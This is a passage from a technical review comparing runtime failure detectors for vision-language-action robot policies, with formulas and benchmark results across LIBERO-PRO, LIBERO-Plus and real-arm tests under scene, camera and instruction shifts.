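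Using VLA-Scope on a real robot would require collecting training data on that robot. In the simulator, VLA-Scope was tested on each task after training on 1,260 shifted rollouts from the other nine, each labelled with its shift category and outcome. Of the 1,400 rollouts in the full set, 649 were failures. Collecting similar data on a real arm would mean creating those shifts physically and letting the robot fail hundreds of times.

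## How failure detectors compare across types of shift

Two other studies from 2026 report scores for each type of shift, which VLA-Scope's published AUROC doesn't separate. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* compares five detectors on 6,000 rollouts of π0.5 in LIBERO-PRO, and Römer and colleagues compare five on 1,800 rollouts of SmolVLA in LIBERO-Plus. The detectors rely on different signals, so they tend to make different kinds of mistakes.

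| Signal | Detectors | A case it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar internal features | RND, Mahalanobis distance | A strange scene that the robot handles well |
| Spread of sampled actions | ACE | A mug that the robot can grasp equally well from two sides |
| Consistency over time | STAC, ACC | A steady plan to take the wrong object |
| Disagreement between copies of the policy | PFD, VFD | A mistake that all the copies share |
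| A classifier trained on failures | SAFE, SAFECAST | A kind of failure missing from its training data |

### What the detectors measure

Random network distillation (RND) uses two small networks that take the policy's internal features as input. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to match its output on familiar observations. The second network's error is usually larger on unfamiliar observations, so RND uses this error as its score.

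Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, measure unfamiliarity with the Mahalanobis distance instead:

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ),

where f is the features just before the policy's output layer, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of those features over the fine-tuning data. If there were only one feature, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 3 would be two standard deviations away and D² would be 4. With many features, Σ also takes account of which ones normally rise and fall together. Seligmann and colleagues calculate D² separately for each planned action and keep the largest value. They always start the policy from the same random noise, so that the score changes only when the observation does.

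FIPER, the detector from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, combines RND with action-chunk entropy (ACE). ACE has the policy plan several times from one observation, with new noise each time, and divides the space around the hand into small cells. With five plans, the entropy is 0 if they all put the hand in the same cell, 0.97 bits if three put it in one cell and two in another, and 2.3 bits if each puts it in a different cell. ACE averages the entropy over the planned actions. A simpler version, called Sampling below, uses the variance of the plans.

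Other detectors compare successive plans. A policy often plans more actions than it executes, so the unexecuted end of one plan covers the same moments as the start of the next. Sentinel, from *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, samples many plans each time and uses a measure called STAC to compare each set with the next where they overlap. It also has a vision-language model judge whether the task is progressing. Action chunk consistency (ACC), the other half of VLA-FAIL, needs only the plans the policy has already made. It divides the average gap between successive plans by how far the hand is moving, because a one-centimetre disagreement matters more when the robot is inserting a peg than when it is crossing the table. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either the ACC score or the Mahalanobis distance is too high, and adds only one to three milliseconds to each decision.

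SAFE trains a small classifier on the policy's internal features, using rollouts known to have succeeded or failed. SAFE and SAFECAST, which builds on it, are the only detectors in the table that need recorded failures for training.

### Disagreement between copies of a policy

When a policy's sampled plans differ, the reason may be harmless, as with the mug that has two good grasps. Perturbation-based failure detection (PFD) tries to isolate uncertainty that comes from gaps in the training data. It makes four slightly altered copies of the policy by adding random numbers to some of its weights:

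W′ = W + (σ/√n) A Bᵀ,

where W is a weight matrix with n inputs, A and B are random matrices with 64 columns each, and σ sets the strength of the change. All five versions, including the original, plan from the same observation and the same noise. If each plan has H actions of D numbers, the score is

u = (1/HD) Σₕ Σⱼ Varₖ(aₕⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾),

where aₕⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the j-th number of the h-th action planned by version k. If the five versions give 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 for one of these numbers, the variance is 0.004. If they give 2, 5, −1, 4 and 0, it is 5.2. The robot executes only the original policy's plan. PFD averages u over the last five decisions, and the highest average in a rollout becomes the rollout's score.

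PFD is based on the idea that training data constrain the policy's behaviour in familiar situations, so a small change to the weights should make little difference there. The choice of σ matters, and the researchers chose it by testing several values on rollouts that included failures. So although PFD needs no training, it needs some labelled failures for tuning.

Velocity-field disagreement (VFD), the method of Römer and colleagues, normally uses a second copy of the policy, fine-tuned separately on the same data in a different order. Policies such as SmolVLA turn noise into a plan over several steps, and at each step the network outputs a velocity, the direction in which to change the unfinished plan. VFD compares the two copies' velocities:

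u = Σₛ [s/(1 − s)] Δs ‖v₁(xₛ, o) − v₂(xₛ, o)‖²,

where s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished plan), Δs is the step size, xₛ is the unfinished plan and o is the observation. The weight s/(1 − s) is 0.25 at s = 0.2 and 4 at s = 0.8, so disagreement about a nearly finished plan counts far more. Römer and colleagues derive this weight from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

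On a real robot, VFD adds 89 milliseconds to a decision that otherwise takes 170. PFD uses a randomly altered copy where VFD uses a second trained one. Making a similar swap in a version of VFD that needs less computation, with nothing else changed, reduced balanced accuracy only from 0.70 to 0.68.

### An alarm level set on familiar successes

Both studies set a conformal threshold. In the PFD study, the researchers ran N successful rollouts under familiar conditions and ranked their scores from lowest to highest. The threshold δ is the k-th score, with

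k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the highest acceptable false alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With N = 50 and α = 0.05, k is 49, so δ is the second-highest of the 50 scores. A new successful rollout under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds δ only if it takes one of the top two, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%.

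This argument holds only if the new rollout is interchangeable with the old ones. If someone changes the tablecloth, every score may rise and the false alarm limit no longer holds. The formula also doesn't guarantee how many failures the detector catches, since a detector that output random numbers would meet the same limit.

### Moved objects, new rooms and altered objects

The PFD study used three of LIBERO-PRO's shifts, with 500 rollouts per shift in each of the four suites. The table gives the average AUROC over the suites. PCA-KMeans, another novelty detector, measures how far the policy's features are from groups of familiar ones.

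| Detector | Position | Environment | Object attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-KMeans | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| RND | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| ACE | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Sampling | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| PFD | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

PFD has the highest average for two of the three shifts, and it scored higher than Sampling in all 12 combinations of shift and suite. Failures look easiest to detect when only the objects' attributes have changed, at least for the three detectors that use actions, but the separate results for PFD make this much less convincing. The number of failures is in brackets.

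| Suite | Position | Environment | Object attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 0.961 (281) | 0.823 (289) | 0.947 (11) |
| LIBERO-Object | 0.640 (395) | 0.803 (121) | 0.958 (32) |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.891 (336) | 0.874 (242) | 0.892 (76) |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.852 (445) | 0.872 (146) | 0.878 (167) |

In LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-10, the type of shift made almost no difference to PFD. Its AUROC on unaltered LIBERO-10 tasks was 0.892, with one altered copy instead of four, so shifts hardly made detection harder in that suite. Nearly all the variation between shift types comes from the other two suites, and the hardest shift is different in each.

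The low average for moved objects is largely due to LIBERO-Object, where PFD scored 0.640 and the other detectors scored between 0.369 and 0.604. Leaving LIBERO-Object out of all three columns makes the comparison fairer. PFD then averages 0.90 for moved objects and 0.86 and 0.91 in the other two columns, while ACE averages 0.88, 0.91 and 0.90 in the same order.

The AUROC of 0.947 for altered objects in LIBERO-Spatial is based on only 11 failures. Each failure accounts for one eleventh of the failure-success pairs used to compute it, so a single failure with a very low score could lower the AUROC by about 0.09.

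PFD's AUROC averaged 0.866, but the balanced accuracy of its alarms averaged only 0.760. Part of the gap probably arises because the researchers set the alarm threshold under familiar conditions and kept it unchanged. When PFD caught a failure, the alarm came on average 56% of the way through the rollout.

### Why detectors might miss a repeated movement

With moved objects in LIBERO-Object, PCA-KMeans scored 0.369 and ACE 0.428. Scores below 0.5 mean that successes tended to look more alarming than failures.

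One hypothesis is that π0.5 often repeated a movement it had learned in training, towards the place where the object used to be. The samples and altered copies would then all agree, and the policy's internal features might also resemble those from training. A successful rollout would need a less practised movement, which could produce more disagreement. This hypothesis is plausible because Zhou and colleagues saw robots reach for an empty spot in some rollouts. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss failures in which features and actions stay consistent, for example when the robot stops or ignores an instruction.

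But detectors sometimes catch repeated movements. PFD raised an alarm before the failure in the LIBERO-Spatial rollout mentioned earlier, in which π0.5 set the bowl down where the plate used to be. PFD's AUROC for moved objects in that suite was 0.961, the highest of all 12.

Another possible explanation is that the AUROC pools ten tasks. On LIBERO-Goal, most of π0.5's successes with moved objects came from a few tasks. If the same is true of LIBERO-Object, and those tasks produce high scores whatever the outcome, the pooled AUROC would be low even if the detector ranked rollouts well within each task. Calculating a separate AUROC for each task would test this explanation, and comparing the arm's path in the missed failures with the training demonstrations would test the first one. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports neither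 analysis and suggests no cause.

### Camera, light and layout

Römer and colleagues tested their detectors on the ten long LIBERO tasks under six LIBERO-Plus shifts, with 30 rollouts for each task and shift. SmolVLA succeeded in 79% of unaltered rollouts. They set each threshold at the 90th percentile of scores from successful, unaltered rollouts, which should give a false alarm rate of about 10% under familiar conditions. Each detector's column shows the share of failures it flagged, then the share of successes it flagged.

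| Shift | SmolVLA succeeds | RND | ACE | VFD | VFD balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 34% | 100%, 78% | 73%, 26% | 90%, 46% | 0.72 |
| Noise | 37% | 100%, 67% | 81%, 33% | 94%, 34% | 0.80 |
| Robot posture | 39% | 99%, 54% | 72%, 20% | 91%, 35% | 0.78 |
| Background | 55% | 100%, 67% | 76%, 27% | 94%, 40% | 0.77 |
| Light | 60% | 100%, 71% | 84%, 32% | 94%, 34% | 0.80 |
| Layout | 64% | 98%, 57% | 65%, 16% | 86%, 23% | 0.81 |

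RND, a novelty detector, caught nearly every failure but also flagged more than half the successes under every shift. Out of 100 rollouts with a moved camera, about 66 fail. RND flags all 66 and about 27 of the 34 successes, so 71% of its alarms are correct, compared with 66% if it flagged every rollout. Another novelty detector, logpZO, performed similarly, flagging 99% of failures and 68% of successes with a moved camera.

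No detector maintained the 10% false alarm rate in shifted scenes. Even ACE, which gave the fewest false alarms of the three in the table, flagged 16% to 33% of successes.

VFD had its lowest balanced accuracy with a moved camera and its highest with a new layout. RND and ACE also did worst with a moved camera, although ACE varied only between 0.73 and 0.76 over the six shifts. VFD's camera result is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across three separately trained versions of the policy.

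A detector can have low balanced accuracy because its threshold is badly set, even when failures still score higher than successes. For example, if moving the camera raises every score, a threshold set on ordinary scenes is too low, and the detector flags many successes. A higher threshold might then work well. An AUROC for each shift would help distinguish a badly set threshold from overlapping scores, but the published results don't include one.

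Novelty detectors can miss failures when nothing in the scene has changed. Römer and colleagues also tested a small policy that pushes a T-shaped block in simulation, without any shift. The policy succeeded only 20% of the time. RND, a novelty detector, flagged 15% of its failures and 14% of its successes, so its alarms barely distinguished the two. VFD flagged 38% of failures and 11% of successes.

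The detection tests excluded language shifts because SmolVLA succeeded in only 6% of those rollouts. A separate experiment altered each instruction in five increasingly drastic ways. As the success rate fell, VFD's uncertainty rose more steadily than the other measures. The experiment compares averages across versions of the instructions, so it doesn't show whether VFD can predict which individual rollouts will fail.

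### Training on one shift and testing on another

A detector trained on failures may learn to recognise the shift that caused them. Mahato and Ren trained a linear classifier on OpenVLA's activations in rollouts with part of the image covered. The classifier scored each time step, and AUROC measured how well these scores separated the last 15 steps before a failure from other steps. The AUROC was 0.972 under the same kind of shift but 0.689 when the image jittered as if the camera were shaking.

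These figures aren't comparable with the AUROCs above because they measure how well detectors rank time steps within failed rollouts, rather than whole rollouts. Both the jitter test and the first test reused the training tasks and starting states, so even 0.689 may overstate performance in new situations.

A simpler monitor measured only how far the activations lay along the line from average success to average failure. Its score fell only slightly, from 0.654 to 0.635, so the classifier lost most of its advantage over this monitor when the shift changed. The remaining signal could reflect real trouble, general image degradation or just progress through the task.

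*SAFECAST* tries to prevent this kind of loss by adding shifted rollouts to SAFE's training and calibration data. In simulation, the added rollouts covered scenes with an extra object and instructions in three new wordings. The researchers then tested the detectors on 2,406 LIBERO-Plus rollouts for each policy, and on a real arm with new objects, new tasks, clutter, lighting changes and different starting postures. The table gives F1 scores averaged over nine alarm levels.

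| Detector | π0, simulation | OpenVLA, simulation | π0, real arm | π0-FAST, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

The shifted data helped in all four cases, but the gains in simulation were small. For π0, it also raised the number of failures in the training data from 16 to 31, so SAFECAST may have benefited from more failures as well as their variety. On the real arm with π0, SAFECAST scored worse than always predicting failure, even at its most sensitive alarm level (0.67).

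The researchers also tried adding only visual changes or only new wordings. For OpenVLA, the best F1 score was 0.922 with visual changes alone and 0.959 with both. For π0, using both also gave the best F1 score, but lowered their other measure, based on the areas under the detectors' curves, to 0.282, from 0.469 with visual changes alone and 0.441 with new wordings alone. A detector that always predicts failure scores 0 on that measure but 0.5 on the usual AUROC, so the values can't be compared with AUROCs from other studies.

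These results concern what to include in the training data. Adding more kinds of change, such as coloured tabletops, dim light and passive-voice instructions, generally gave worse results than adding only the extra object and the new wordings. The results don't show whether failures caused by new wordings are harder to detect than those caused by visual changes, because the test rollouts mixed the two.

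### Results on real robots

The PFD study included a real-arm test of π0.5, fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations with a green cup. The researchers then had it put a black cup in a box 50 times, and it failed 20 times. RND had the highest AUROC, at 0.948, followed by PFD at 0.862, PCA-KMeans at 0.822, Sampling at 0.803 and ACE at 0.716. RND's lead over PFD is uncertain with so few rollouts, but the result differs clearly from the simulated tests, where RND averaged well below PFD. The researchers suggest that unfamiliarity may be a better guide to failure when there is only one task and little else varies.

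PFD also needed a different setting for the real arm. In simulation, it worked best with σ = 0.6. On a separate set of green-cup rollouts, its AUROC fell from 0.750 at σ = 0.1 to 0.400 at σ = 0.3, so the setting from simulation would probably have been useless.

Römer and colleagues added fruit, a pan and other unfamiliar objects to the background of three real tasks. SmolVLA succeeded in 85 of 152 rollouts. For each detector, the table compares the shares of failures and successes it flagged in these rollouts with its averages on LIBERO-Plus.

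| Detector | LIBERO-Plus: failures, successes | Real robot: failures, successes |
|---|---|---|
| RND | 99%, 65% | 98%, 60% |
| logpZO | 99%, 63% | 90%, 51% |
| ACE | 75%, 25% | 22%, 15% |
| STAC | 65%, 25% | 4%, 17% |
| VFD | 92%, 34% | 60%, 13% |

On the three real tasks, the novelty detectors again raised many correct alarms and many false ones. ACE and STAC, which had been fairly good in simulation, missed most failures. VFD had the best balanced accuracy overall (0.73), but its score ranged from 0.60 for putting a brick in a drawer to 0.81 for stacking bowls. This range was wider than the one across the six simulated shifts, although all three real tasks had the same kind of shift.

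The choice of policy can affect how detectors compare as much as the task does. Seligmann and colleagues tested six detectors with π0.5 and X-VLA, both on LIBERO-Plus and in six real tasks with about 80 rollouts each. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a detector can catch most failures with few false alarms. On LIBERO-Plus, STAC was the best of the six with X-VLA and the worst with π0.5. But averaged over the six real-robot tasks, it was the worst with X-VLA (0.48) and the second best with π0.5 (0.78).

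Seligmann and colleagues conclude that ACC and the Mahalanobis distance catch different failures and that only the combination works well across tasks, but their averages don't show a gain in accuracy from combining them. On the real tasks, ACC alone averaged about 0.95 with X-VLA and 0.83 with π0.5, while the combination averaged 0.94 and 0.77. The clearest benefit of the combination is earlier detection with X-VLA on LIBERO-Plus. They report results by task rather than by type of shift, so the results don't show which shifts each signal handles best.

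### Detecting a heavy or slippery object

LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus don't change mass or friction, so neither comparison of detectors by type of shift covers failures caused by, for example, a heavy or greasy mug. FIPER's rope-folding test comes closer to covering such failures, but it also varies the rope's layout.

Judging by the detectors' designs, none of their signals can reveal a greasy mug before the robot touches it. Römer and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with judging difficulty from uncertainty about the opening image, since a scene may look simple but involve complicated contact. Once the mug slips, the camera may show it tilting or falling. RND or VFD could then respond to the unfamiliar view, and ACC could respond if the policy abruptly changes its plan.

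Detectors that compare successive plans or altered copies of the policy could also miss a dropped object. Some policies carry on as if they were still holding it, as ACT often did in Yu and Qiu's tests. If the arm drops a mug but still moves smoothly to the cupboard, successive plans agree, and altered copies of the policy may agree too. A detector would then have to detect that the gripper is empty, which depends on whether the cameras show this and whether the policy's features reflect it.
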